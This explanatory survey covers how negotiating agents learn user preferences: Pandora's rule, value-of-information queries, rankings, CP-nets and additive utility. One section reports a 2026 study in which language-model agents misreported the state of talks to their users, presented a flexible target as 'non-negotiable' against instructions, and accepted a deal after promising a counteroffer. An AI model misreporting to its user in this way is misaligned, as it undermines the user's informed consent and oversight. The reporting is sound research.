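In this model, the agent starts with a probability distribution over what each deal is worth to the user, perhaps based on earlier negotiations or on the average user. Asking the user about a deal reveals its exact value, at a cost c.

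Baarslag and Gerding recognized that choosing which deals to ask the user about is a form of *Pandora's problem*, which the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979. In this problem, someone faces closed boxes with unknown prizes, pays to open as many as they like, and keeps one prize. Here the boxes are deals, and the agent opens one by asking the user about it.

Take the case of one deal with an unknown value X and another with a known value y. If the agent asks nothing, it gets y. If it asks, it can choose the better deal but pays for the question, so on average it gets

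E[max(X, y)] − c = y + E[max(X − y, 0)] − c

The question is therefore worth asking if E[max(X − y, 0)], the average amount by which X beats y, is larger than c. (Cases where X is lower count as zero, because the agent can ignore a disappointing answer.) This average shrinks as y rises. The *index* of the unknown deal is the value z at which asking and stopping are equally good:

E[max(X − z, 0)] = c

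*Pandora's rule* extends this to many deals. The agent asks about the deal with the highest index, then the next highest, and stops once the best value it has found is above every remaining index.

Suppose two deals are each worth 0.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each question subtracts 0.02 from the agent's payoff. For each deal, the agent finds the threshold z at which the deal's average excess over z, counted as zero when the deal is worth less than z, equals 0.02. The first deal could be worth anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Its average excess is (1 − z)²/2, which gives z = 0.8. The second is worth between 0.3 and 0.7, again with all values equally likely. Its average excess is (0.7 − z)²/0.8, which gives z ≈ 0.57. The agent asks about the first deal first because it could be worth much more than its average, and a bad answer loses the agent only 0.02.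 If the answer is above 0.57, the agent stops. Otherwise, it asks about the second deal and takes the better one.

This earns about 0.60 on average after costs, hardly more than the 0.59 from always asking about both. The advantage grows with the number of deals. If there were ten deals like the first, the agent would stop at the first answer above 0.8. It would ask roughly 4.5 questions on average and earn 0.79, compared with 0.71 if it asked about all ten.

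We can show that no other order does better by replacing the cost of each question with the amount by which the answer exceeds z, since the definition of z makes the two equal on average. If the agent asks about a deal and takes it, the deal then contributes X minus that excess, which is the smaller of X and z. If the agent asks about a deal and leaves it, the deal contributes nothing, or a loss if X was above z. So no plan can average more than the expected value of the largest min(X, z) among the deals. Pandora's rule achieves this maximum because an agent that follows it always takes a deal that turns out to be worth more than its index.

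The rule is also quick to apply, because the agent can calculate each index separately and sort the indices once before it starts asking. Working backwards through every possible series of answers, by contrast, soon becomes impractical.

### How the chance of acceptance enters

A deal that the user would love is no use if the counterpart refuses it. Baarslag and Gerding therefore apply Pandora's rule to the expected utility of proposing a deal, pU + (1 − p)α, instead of to its value U for the user. Here p is the chance that the counterpart accepts, and α is what the agent expects to get otherwise. Rearranging the equation for the index gives

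z = (1 − p)α + pz′, where E[max(X − z′, 0)] = c/p

The agent should therefore treat a question as more burdensome when the chance of acceptance is low. If the chance is one in four, it should treat the question as if it were four times as burdensome.

This can reverse the order of the two deals. Suppose the counterpart has already offered the second deal, so it is certain to be available, but has only a 25% chance of accepting the first. A rejection leaves the agent with 0.2. The effective cost of asking about the first deal is now 0.08, which gives z′ = 0.6 and an index of 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.30. The second deal still has an index of 0.57, so the agent asks about it first. The user's answer will be at least 0.3, so the agent accepts the offer without asking about the first deal. With these numbers, the order changes when the chance of acceptance falls below about 67%.

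Baarslag and Gerding give an example in which an agent negotiates to buy software for a user called Alice. The negotiation is nearly over, going without the software has a utility of 0.2 for her, and each question the agent asks her reduces her utility by 0.2.

| Deal | Possible value to Alice | Chance that the supplier accepts | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 to 1 | 100% | 0.37 |
| Second | 0.4 to 0.6 | 100% | 0.30 |
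| Third | 0.8 to 0.9 | 50% | 0.325 |

The agent asks about the first deal and accepts it if it is worth more than 0.325. Otherwise, it asks about the third deal and proposes it. After costs, this plan yields about 0.35 on average.

Alice would do better if her agent asked nothing and proposed the third deal straight away, which is worth 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.525 on average. The agent cannot do this because it may only propose deals whose exact value it has learned, even though the third deal is worth at least 0.8 to Alice and could not leave her worse off than no deal. A designer could lift this restriction for deals whose worst possible value is good enough. Pandora's rule would then no longer always be optimal, because it is designed for problems where a box must be opened before it can be taken.

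### Results with simulated users

Baarslag and Gerding tested the rule in 200 random scenarios, each with ten possible deals, and ran every negotiation ten times. No deal was worth 0.25. They compared the rule with four other ways of asking:

- one random question in every round
- questions about all ten deals
- questions about the deals with the highest expected value after the cost
- the same, plus a question about every deal the counterpart offered

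Pandora's rule did significantly better than all of them when the penalty per question was between 0.1 and 0.7. With no penalty, it did exactly as well as asking about everything. At a penalty of about 0.65, the agent did best to ask nothing and walk away with 0.25. The rule also scored close to an agent that was penalized for its questions but knew in advance which deals the counterpart would accept.

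How quickly the agents conceded made little difference. Baarslag and Gerding report that agents that conceded early did slightly better than those that held out, but the settings they print for the two strategies are swapped relative to their formula, so the agents that held out may have done slightly better.

These tests simulated both the user and the counterpart in ways that suited the method. The computer drew the user's true values from the same distributions the agent assumed, and it chose the counterpart's acceptable deals using the agent's own estimates of p. With real people, the agent's starting beliefs would be less accurate. The costs at which the rule won are also high. In the job domain, a cost of 0.1 would be nearly 58 points on the candidate's scale, as much as seven periods of delay.

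A more basic limitation is that the model treats the values of different deals as independent. An agent that learns one contract is worth 0.9 learns nothing about another that differs only in the company car. This does little harm with ten deals, but with 1,296 the agent misses most of the information it could get from each answer. If utility is additive, the agent could work out the value of every contract in the job domain from the values of 15 well-chosen ones. Baarslag and Gerding acknowledge that asking about the weights of the issues would be more effective for additive preferences.

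### Questions with rough answers

Few people could say that a contract is worth exactly 0.63 to them. Baarslag and Gerding also allow other questions, such as comparisons between deals, as long as the agent can turn the answers into an exact value. Baarslag and Kaisers's 2017 model drops this requirement. The agent can ask any question with a fixed list of possible answers, such as whether a deal is worth more than 0.75 or which of two deals is better. Each answer changes the agent's beliefs but may leave some uncertainty.

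The agent judges a question by its *value of information*, which is how much better it expects to do with the answer than without it. To calculate this, it plans the whole series of offers it would make before the deadline. If it plans to propose deals x₁, x₂ and so on, and the counterpart accepts each with probability a₁, a₂ and so on, the chance of agreeing on the third deal is (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)a₃. The agent multiplies each such chance by the deal's expected value to the user and adds up the results. It then does the following for each question:

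1. It finds the best plan given what it knows now.
2. It finds the best plan for each possible answer, and averages their values according to how likely the answers are.
3. It subtracts the first value from the second. The result is the value of information.

It asks the question for which this value exceeds the cost by the most, or none if no question is worth its cost.

Baarslag and Kaisers use the example of a household whose agent trades battery power with a neighbor. The agent can offer power now, which is worth a known amount to the user, or power in 15 minutes, which is worth somewhere between 0.5 and 1. It can ask the user whether the later deal is worth more than 0.75. Suppose the immediate deal is worth 0.7 and the neighbor has a 60% chance of accepting either deal. Without asking, the agent should propose the later deal first, because it is worth 0.75 on average, and then the immediate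 deal if the neighbor refuses. This plan has an expected value of 0.618. If the user answers no, the later deal's average value falls to 0.625 and the agent should start with the immediate deal, while a yes leaves the order unchanged. The two answers are equally likely, so asking raises the expected value to 0.6315, a gain of 0.0135.

If the agent had time for only one offer, the same question would be worth more, 0.0225, because the agent could not make up for a poor choice with a second offer. If the immediate deal were worth only 0.6, the question would be worth nothing, because an answer has value only if it could change what the agent does, and here the agent would propose the later deal first whatever the answer.

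The agent can build its plan by repeatedly adding the deal that improves it most, then sorting the deals from best to worst for the user. Baarslag and Kaisers prove that this method finds the best single question. But the method is *myopic*: it judges each question as if it were the last. In the battery example with an immediate deal worth 0.6, a no to the first question would narrow the later deal's range to between 0.5 and 0.75. A second question, whether the later deal is worth more than 0.625, could then change the plan. A myopic agent that could only split the remaining range in half would never ask the second question, because it would judge the first one worthless.

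Unlike the 2015 agent, this one can propose deals whose value is uncertain. In the model, disagreement is worth zero, the lowest possible score, so no deal can leave the user worse off than having no deal. In simulations on an existing negotiation platform, the method did better than the alternatives Baarslag and Kaisers tried, even when some of its assumptions did not hold. Again, no real users answered the questions.

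### Learning from a partial ranking

People find it easier to rank deals than to score them, so an agent can also start from a short ranking. If the user's preferences are additive, each comparison in the ranking limits what the user's tables of points could contain. Imagine that a job candidate puts four contracts in this order, from best to worst:

1. no pension and an 8-hour day
2. a 20% pension and a 9-hour day
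3. no pension and a 9-hour day
4. a 20% pension and a 10-hour day

The first two contracts show that she values cutting the workday from nine hours to eight more than the whole pension. The last two show the same for cutting it from ten hours to nine. Her agent can therefore give up the pension in exchange for an eight-hour day, even though she has not given it any numbers.

With six issues and a longer ranking, the agent can use *linear programming*, a standard method for finding the best numbers that satisfy a list of inequalities. It looks for tables in which every contract scores at least as high as the one ranked below it. If no tables fit, because the user made a mistake or her preferences are not additive, the agent chooses the tables that violate the ranking by the smallest total amount.

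Many different tables usually fit the same ranking. The ranking doesn't include how much the candidate prefers one contract to the next, so the agent cannot use it to judge whether a better contract is worth another period of delay or the risk of a rejection. A further question helps most when the tables that still fit imply different answers. If they all put a contract in the same place, the agent learns nothing by asking the user to place it. The agent can also learn about many deals from one answer by using a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar deals have similar values.

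In the 2020 Automated Negotiation League, an agent learned from each query where one more outcome belonged in the user's ranking. The organizers' software played the user and answered from a complete set of preferences that the agent could not see. It always answered immediately and consistently, and its preferences never changed, so the contest rewarded agents for using queries sparingly but not for coping with unreliable answers.

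### A short interview before the market opens

Two experiments in which Anthropic had agents trade on behalf of its employees show how much an agent can learn from a brief conversation with a real person.

In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees for Project Deal, spending less than ten minutes with each. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. The agents then negotiated without consulting anyone, even to approve a deal. Anthropic says agents in the real world should not work this way. In the market whose trades the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants rated the deals as fair, with scores close to the middle of a seven-point scale, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

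One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had correctly worked out his taste but lacked a fact he could have supplied in seconds. If the agent had asked him to approve the purchase, he would probably have turned it down.

Anthropic also ran three parallel markets to compare its models. Agents based on the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Of the 28 people whom each model represented once in the two mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance. Users may not have noticed the difference because it was small, or because they cared more about the items than about a few dollars. Either way, a developer cannot judge from users' satisfaction alone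 whether an agent has represented them well.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), a more controlled sequel, measured how much information the agents had about their users. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. Each chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, then sent an agent to an open trading floor to pitch the book and bargain with the other agents. The aim was to send everyone home with a book they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could compare their rankings with the ones their agents would have given.

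The two orders agreed on 61% of pairs. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but random guessing would agree on 50%. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agents got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. For a typical pair, an agent that swapped one book for the other because it thought its user preferred it would make the user worse off 39% of the time, however well it bargained.

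This fits Anthropic's main conclusion that the agents traded well and the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. Better bargaining could not have fixed this. A longer interview might have helped, as might a few questions about the books on offer, which are the kind Pandora's rule selects.

Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did. In Project Deal, too, telling an agent to be aggressive had no significant effect on whether it sold an item or on the price, once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave such instructions. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a *Financial Times* article, adds that agents told to be tough and merciless did slightly better in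 the book trial. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books lower on their lists so that every agent could bring one home. Users who wanted the best book for themselves might have objected, and an agent cannot know whether its user would accept a less preferred book for the sake of others unless it asks.

All the participants in both projects worked for the company that built the agents. They probably knew better than most people what to tell a language model, so an agent might learn less from a five-minute chat with someone else.

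### Agents whose users stay involved

Baarslag and his colleagues model a question as a simple exchange in which the user loses some patience and the agent gains some knowledge. When the agent is a language model, talking with the user can also change how it bargains. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, from October 2026, tests this in 11,200 negotiations with eight language models and seven games, including splitting $100, selling a bicycle and dividing camping supplies.

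In half of the negotiations, both agents received a full description of their user's preferences at the start and could not talk to a user. In the other half, one agent could talk to a user instead of receiving the description. It could consult the user before the negotiation and at any point during it, and it needed the user's consent to close a deal. The user could not see the messages between the two agents. GPT-5.6 Terra, a language model from OpenAI, played the user.

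The researchers also tested two less active users. One answered every message with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". The other talked normally at first, then gave only stock replies.

| User | Change in the agent's payout | Misbehavior towards the user | Misbehavior towards the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.6% |
| Passive throughout | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Active at the start only | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
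| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

Payouts are relative to those of agents without a user, and the misbehavior columns show the share of negotiations with at least one instance of misbehavior. About half of the gain came from the opening conversation, and the rest came from consulting the user during the negotiation. This is some of the most direct evidence that such consultation can add to what an agent learns beforehand.

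But the active users seem to have helped mainly by making their agents hold out for more. The gain probably did not come from better knowledge of the user's preferences, since the agents without a user already had a complete description of them. It was largest in the two simplest games, at 36% when the agents haggled over the price of a single item and 26% when they split $100. In the $100 game, an agent can only get a larger share of an agreed split by leaving less for the other side. There was no significant gain in the two games about dividing several kinds of item, where knowing the user's priorities should help most.

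The agents' offers support this explanation. With a user, agents made 5.0 offers on average, compared with 2.9 without one, and conceded in smaller steps in six of the seven games. They also presented a flexible wish as a fixed demand in 17% of negotiations, compared with 3% without a user. One user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and asked the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable". Presenting wishes as demands was almost unrelated to the payout.

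Agents misbehaved towards their users mostly by misreporting the state of the talks, which they did in 13% of negotiations. In one game, an agent urged its user to accept a deal, claiming that the seller would not lower the price, although the seller had never said so. In another, an agent told a passive user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system". Agents with a user also made more false or misleading statements to their counterparts. Longer talks accounted for only about a third of that increase.

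The rates varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, misbehaved towards its user in 50% of negotiations, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.6%. Without Haiku, the average falls from 14.3% to about 9%. The two OpenAI models had the lowest rates, but part of the gap may come from the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also an OpenAI model. The misbehavior did not earn the agents higher payouts, which suggests it was a failing rather than a successful tactic.

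Misreporting weakens the protection that consultation should give. A user who approves a deal because of a false account of the alternatives has not really agreed to it, and answers to misleading questions can also mislead the agent. A designer could reduce the problem by having ordinary software show the user the exact current offer instead of the agent's summary. The experiment tested only simulated users, so real people might catch more of these errors or fewer.

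Developers have not settled how often an agent should consult its user. According to 凤凰网, a person familiar with the work said that Anthropic was weighing both this and how suspicious an agent should be of the AI on the other side. The company has reportedly asked law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while keeping the outcome fair. It has also explored having users sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules. Anthropic declined to comment.

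## Where additive utility holds and where it fails

An agent that can ask its user only a few questions has to infer how the user values contracts it never asked about. Most designs described so far do this by assuming additive utility, in which each term of a contract adds a fixed number of points. If the value of one term to the user depends on another term, the inferences can be wrong even when every answer was accurate.

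### The condition for additivity

Take two issues, and let a and b be any two values of the first and x and y any two values of the second. A person's utilities over these issues are additive only if

u(a, x) + u(b, y) = u(a, y) + u(b, x)

for every choice of a, b, x and y. Moving two terms across gives u(a, x) − u(b, x) = u(a, y) − u(b, y). In other words, replacing b with a changes the score by the same amount whatever happens on the other issue, as when a company car adds 40 points whatever the working hours.

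When the condition holds, it is always possible to write a separate table of points for each issue. With b and y as fixed reference values, the condition becomes

u(a, x) = u(a, y) + [u(b, x) − u(b, y)]

The term u(a, y) now depends only on the first issue and the bracketed term only on the second, so they can serve as the two tables. With more than two issues, the condition has to hold for every pair of issues, whatever values the others take.

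Assuming additive utility greatly reduces how many numbers are needed to describe a person's preferences. The six tables in the job domain have 20 entries in total, but five are redundant, because adding 10 points throughout one table and subtracting 10 throughout another leaves every contract's score the same. The zero point and unit of the scale are also arbitrary, which leaves 13 free numbers. Without additivity, each of the 1,296 contracts needs its own score, which leaves 1,294 free numbers after fixing the zero and unit. In the tobacco domain, there are 12 free numbers with additivity and 574 without it.

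### A company car at two sites

Imagine that the employer has one site in town and another far outside it, and that the place of work is open to negotiation. The candidate needs a car to reach the remote site. In town, a car is a nuisance because she has nowhere to park it. With invented scores, her preferences and the best additive approximation to them are:

| Contract | True score | Additive fit |
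|---|---|---|
| Car, remote site | 100 | 72.5 |
| No car, remote site | 0 | 27.5 |
| Car, town | 50 | 77.5 |
| No car, town | 60 | 32.5 |

The condition fails badly, since 100 + 60 = 160 while 50 + 0 = 50. The fit in the last column is the additive function with the smallest total squared error. Contracts with a car average 75 points and those without average 30, so the fit makes a car worth 45 points at either site. Contracts in town average 55 points and those at the remote site average 50, so the fit adds 5 points for town. It therefore ranks town with a car highest, at 77.5 points, although she would rather work in town without a car.

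An additive function adds the same value for a car at either site, but the candidate wants a car at the remote site and not in town. So no choice of numbers can even put her four contracts in the right order.

### Consequences for inference, offers and acceptance

Suppose the candidate first asks for a car at the remote site, then offers to work in town without a car, and finally offers to work in town with one. Her offers run from best to worst for her, as most opponent models assume. An agent that uses conflict-based modeling treats earlier offers as preferred. Her two offers that include a car differ only in the site, and the remote site came earlier, so the agent infers that she prefers the remote site. Her two offers for town differ only in the car, and the one without it came earlier, so the agent infers that she doesn't want a car. It wrongly concludes that her ideal contract is the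 remote site with no car, which is worth nothing to her.

Her offers don't reveal the error, because someone who actually disliked cars, and cared even more about working at the remote site, could have made the same offers in the same order. A frequency model would make a different mistake. It would count "car" twice and "town" twice, and wrongly predict that she wants a car in town.

An employer's agent that relied on conflict-based modeling might offer the remote site without a car as a generous concession. The candidate's own agent could also make bad trades if it used the additive fit. The fit assigns a car 45 points at every site, so the agent would give up a pension worth 40 points to get her a car in town. It would record a gain of 5 points, but she would lose 50 points, 40 for the pension and 10 for the unwanted car.

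The candidate's agent can reject offers it should accept and accept offers it should reject. If the employer offered a car at the remote site, which is her best possible contract, the agent would score the offer at 72.5. Under the standard rule, it would reject the offer and propose a car in town, which it scores at 77.5 but which is worth only half as much to her. If having no deal were worth 20 points to her, the agent would accept the remote site without a car, because it scores that contract at 27.5 instead of its true value of 0.

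The QOAgent's rules do not depend on additivity. Its Luce numbers and ranks use only the scores of whole deals, so a designer could give it a table of 1,296 unrelated scores, or include a type of counterpart with non-additive preferences. The restriction to additive preferences comes from the software that Lin and colleagues built for entering them, which attaches a value to each option of each issue. Hindriks and Tykhonov's agent itself depends on additivity, because it builds its hypotheses about the counterpart from separate issues.

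### Why the human trials could not expose the problem

The students who bargained with the QOAgent were given additive score sheets and told to play by them. For those who did, the condition for additivity held by construction, and one of the agent's three types had the student's exact score function. The trials could therefore test how well the agent bargained with people whose preferences were additive, but not whether people's preferences are additive.

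Both scenarios contain terms that would naturally depend on each other. In the tobacco talks, England can cut its other aid by the amount of the new fund. The cut costs Zimbabwe $10 billion if the fund is $10 billion and $100 billion if the fund is $100 billion. If Zimbabwe cared only about the net amount, a larger fund would be worth a lot to it without the cut and nothing with it. In the job domain, the pension contribution is a percentage of salary, so 20% means $1,400 a month on the lowest salary and $4,000 on the highest. An additive score sheet has to give that 20% the same points in both cases.

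Students who thought about the situation therefore had reasons to depart from their score sheets. This could explain why Lin and colleagues got the impression from the logs that people weighed an offer's content more than its points, especially in the job domain. But that impression is only weak evidence of non-additive preferences, because the students may have had additive preferences with different weights from those on the score sheets, or may not have bothered to use the calculator. Lin and colleagues also don't report how many offers people judged this way. To separate these explanations, a researcher could check whether the same person gives up more for a 20% pension when the salary is high than when it is low.

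The same limitation applies to the evidence that the agent can move between domains. Its designers called it generic after testing it in a single domain, so testing it in a second domain checked that claim. The two domains differ in their number of possible deals, in what happens without an agreement, and in whether delay can help a player. The agent averaged more points than people in every role, which suggests that its rules work despite such differences. But the results show transfer only between additive domains, and both domains also had a short list of types that included the right one and players from the same university.

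### Conditional preference networks

A *conditional preference network*, or CP-net, lets people describe without numbers how their preferences depend on each other. It is a diagram with a node for each issue. An arrow from season to location means that the preferred location depends on the season, so the user ranks the locations once for summer and once for winter. Each ranking applies when all other issues stay the same.

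For *Heuristics for using CP-nets in utility-based negotiation without knowing utilities* (2014), Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues asked ten students and academics about their holiday preferences. The holidays varied in country, hotel location, room type, season, length and transport, which gave 216 possible outcomes. All ten participants reported at least one dependency, and nine reported three or more. If someone's ranking of countries really reverses between summer and winter, no additive function can represent it. The study is some of the most direct evidence that ordinary preferences can violate additivity, though the sample was tiny and the software may have prompted some dependencies by having people choose them from a list.

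The extra detail required a moderate number of questions. Six issues without dependencies need six rankings, while these participants gave between 7 and 17, about 13 on average. They also had to provide numerical scores for comparison, and Aydoğan and colleagues observed that participants found scoring harder than ranking.

A CP-net leaves many pairs of deals unranked. It may show that someone prefers summer to winter and three weeks to one, but not whether they would choose one week in summer over three in winter. An agent that needs to compare all deals has to fill these gaps. The most successful method in the study scored each holiday by counting the steps in the longest chain of single improvements from the worst holiday to that one. If the best holiday is nine steps up, one that is four steps up scores 4/9, or about 0.44.

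Agents using this method negotiated 1,000 times against programs. They averaged 0.96 on a scale where each person's best holiday scored 1, compared with 0.97 for agents that had the person's numerical scores and 0.82 for agents that used random scores. They reached agreement in an average of 24 rounds instead of 43. The loss was largest for the participant who had reported only one dependency (0.85 compared with 0.91). This may be because an arrow in a CP-net also implies that one issue matters more than another, so a network with few arrows reveals little about priorities.

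The experiment shows that rankings can work almost as well as numbers, but not how much an agent gains by representing dependencies, because it did not include an agent that used an additive approximation of the same people's preferences. Requiring the numerical scores to fit the CP-net also favored the method. The opponents were simple programs with additive preferences.

The group had earlier tested the approach in simulated negotiations over renting an apartment (*Heuristic-based Approaches for CP-Nets in Negotiation*, Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2011). The agent that counted steps did at least as well as one with full numerical scores in 163 of 200 negotiations with no dependencies, 156 with one, and 179 with two. Dependencies did not consistently make the rankings harder to use.

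The 2014 CP-net software did not allow circular dependencies, such as the one in the company-car example. The candidate's preference about the car depends on the site, but her preference about the site also depends on the car, since she would choose the remote site with a car and town without one. The method also builds a graph with a node for every possible deal. The agent builds this graph only once, before the talks, but it grows exponentially with the number of issues.

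### Gaussian-process utilities

A *Gaussian process* represents the agent's uncertainty about the score of every deal, along with a measure of how similar any two deals are. Leahu, Kaisers and Baarslag, in *Automated Negotiation with Gaussian Process-based Utility Models*, designed an agent that learns by asking its user to compare two deals. The user can also say that neither is better. If the deals' underlying scores are G(v) and G(w), the chance that the user reports preferring v is

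P(v preferred to w) = Φ((G(v) − G(w) − δ) / ς)

Here Φ turns its input into a probability using the bell curve, δ is a difference too small for the user to care about, and ς measures how unreliable the answers are. If the user prefers v to w, the agent raises its estimates for deals that resemble v more than w and lowers them for deals that resemble w more.

Whether this avoids the company-car problem depends on the measure of similarity. Suppose two contracts have a similarity of 1 if they match on both the car and the site, 0.5 if they match on one, and 0.25 if they match on neither. The candidate says she would rather have a car at the remote site than not. The estimate for a car at the remote site rises in proportion to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while the estimate for a car in town rises in proportion to 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The agent guesses she would like a car in town too, but can reverse this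 if she says otherwise.

If contracts that match on neither issue instead have a similarity of zero, both estimates rise by the same amount. Similarity is then a sum of separate contributions from the car and the site, so the agent is again assuming additive utility. When the candidate says she would rather not have a car in town, her two answers largely cancel out.

Leahu and colleagues tested the agent in simulations with ten options arranged along a single scale, like colors in a spectrum. Each question reduced the final payoff by a fixed percentage. With a 3% penalty per question, the agent asked 1.8 questions on average and scored 6.5 after the penalty. With no penalty, it asked 10 and scored 7.7. It would have scored 8 with complete knowledge of both sides' preferences. An agent that asked roughly four randomly chosen questions scored between 4.0 and 4.8. Choosing questions carefully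 helped, but the simulations had only one issue, so there were no dependencies between issues to discover.

Leahu and colleagues say that the method can be extended to several issues by adjusting the measure of similarity. This would take more computation, because the agent scores each deal by comparing it with all the others. Ten deals require 100 comparisons after each answer, while the job domain would require about 1.7 million. The agent could also ask about any of 839,160 pairs of contracts, so a designer would probably have it consider only a sample of them.

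### Interactions and constraints

Another solution is to keep the additive tables and add terms for particular combinations. Let c be 1 if the candidate gets a car and 0 if not, and let t be 1 for town and 0 for the remote site. Her scores are then exactly

u = 100c + 60t − 110ct

The last term corrects the error with a single extra number. A utility function is *k-additive* if it needs terms for combinations of up to k issues, so this one is 2-additive. The number of free numbers in the job domain depends on how many combinations the designer allows:

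| Preferences in the job domain | Free numbers |
|---|---|
| Additive | 13 |
| Only salary and hours interact | 17 |
| Any two issues may interact | 94 |
| No restriction | 1,294 |

One known dependency is therefore cheap to include, but allowing for every possible pair makes the agent's learning problem about seven times as large.

Interactions also make it harder to find good deals, because the agent can no longer choose the best value for each issue separately. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (Robu and Klein, 2025) reduces the number of combinations to check by using a graph in which lines connect the issues that interact. If one issue connects a group of four to a group of three, and every issue has two possible values, checking all combinations takes 2⁸ = 256 evaluations. A mediator can instead fix the connecting issue, find the best values for each group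 separately, and repeat this for the connecting issue's other value, which takes 2 × (2⁴ + 2³) = 48 evaluations.

With 50 two-valued issues and 50 interactions between them, checking every possible deal would take about 1.1 quadrillion evaluations. Robu and Klein's method needed an average of about 61,000 when a few issues had most of the interactions, and about 807,000 when the interactions were random. If the parties only compared deals instead of scoring them, the mediator needed roughly four to five and a half times as many queries.

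A person could not answer this many queries, though a program that already has the utility function could. The method also has to know which issues interact before it can divide up the graph, and the effort of learning this from the user is not counted. Robu and Klein generated their graphs and scores at random. They argue that real preferences are likely to have relatively few interactions, but their experiments do not test this.

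Baarslag and colleagues describe another option, in which a deal earns points for each constraint it satisfies. The candidate might give 100 points to any contract that combines the remote site with a car. People often express their wishes this way, although they would still have to assign a number to each wish. According to the survey, even calculating the utility of a single offer can be extremely hard in some domains with non-additive preferences. Robu and Klein report that designers have explored constraint-based preferences in the international competition for negotiating agents and in systems where a mediator searches for a deal.

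### Recent tests with people's own preferences

Some newer experiments let people use their own preferences but still score them additively. In their 2026 study with a robot, Keskin and colleagues asked 66 students to rank four aspects of a holiday and the options for each. The software then converted these rankings into additive scores, with weights of 0.48, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.04. A participant who wanted to stay on a boat in Venice, but not in Miami, could not express this. Yet all ten people in the 2014 study had reported such dependencies when describing their ideal holidays.

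The robot's preferences were additive by design, so the software measured the robot's gains correctly. But Keskin and colleagues' finding that the participants' utility did not change significantly is based on additive scores, which may not reflect how much people would have enjoyed those holidays.

Other recent studies assign the preferences. *PieArena* gave students private instructions for their roles and had them bargain with language models, in 89 sessions about a property sale and 55 about a job. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* observes that existing benchmarks where agents negotiate for a user represent that user only through a description written beforehand. The paper itself used simulated users.

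Anthropic's trading experiments are an exception, because its employees described what they really wanted. Additivity failed when one agent bought its user a second identical snowboard, since a snowboard is worth much less to someone who already has one. A language model can interpret a statement such as "I only want a car if I'm working at the remote site." But no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared additive and non-additive agents that bargain over people's own preferences, so it is unclear how much such statements improve deals.

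### The case for keeping additive utility

Baarslag and colleagues call additivity the most common assumption about the structure of utility in negotiation and describe it as giving up expressive power for efficiency. The strongest practical argument for it is that people reveal very little during a negotiation. Four offers are too few to estimate even 13 free numbers reliably, let alone 94. To discover that the car and the site interact, an agent needs to know how the person feels about different combinations of the two, but the same few offers will usually also vary the salary and hours. An agent using a more flexible model would have to guess most of the model's numbers.

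Additive utility can also be a good approximation when dependencies are mild. Suppose another candidate likes a car at both sites, but a little more at the remote one:

| Contract | True score | Additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| Car, town | 90 | 95 |
| Car, remote site | 60 | 55 |
| No car, town | 50 | 45 |
| No car, remote site | 0 | 5 |

Every estimate is off by only 5 points and the order is correct, so an agent using the additive fit would usually make the same choices as one with the true scores. The fit for the company-car candidate was off by 27.5 points and showed the opposite of her actual preference about having a car in town.

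A designer who expects a strong dependency can often remove it by redefining the issues. The car and the site could become one issue with four values, which keeps the utility function additive across issues and adds just one free parameter. In the tobacco talks, the parties could negotiate the aid cut in dollars instead of as a share of the fund. In the job talks, they could negotiate the pension contribution in dollars instead of as a percentage. Using dollars would remove the dependencies that come from the arithmetic, though people's preferences might still have others.

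Additivity is easier to justify for the counterpart's preferences than for the user's, because a mistake about the user can do more harm and the user can answer questions. An agent could use an additive model of the counterpart and ask its user, for each issue, whether their preference on it depends on any of the others. In the job domain, this would take six questions, plus follow-ups on any dependencies the user reports.
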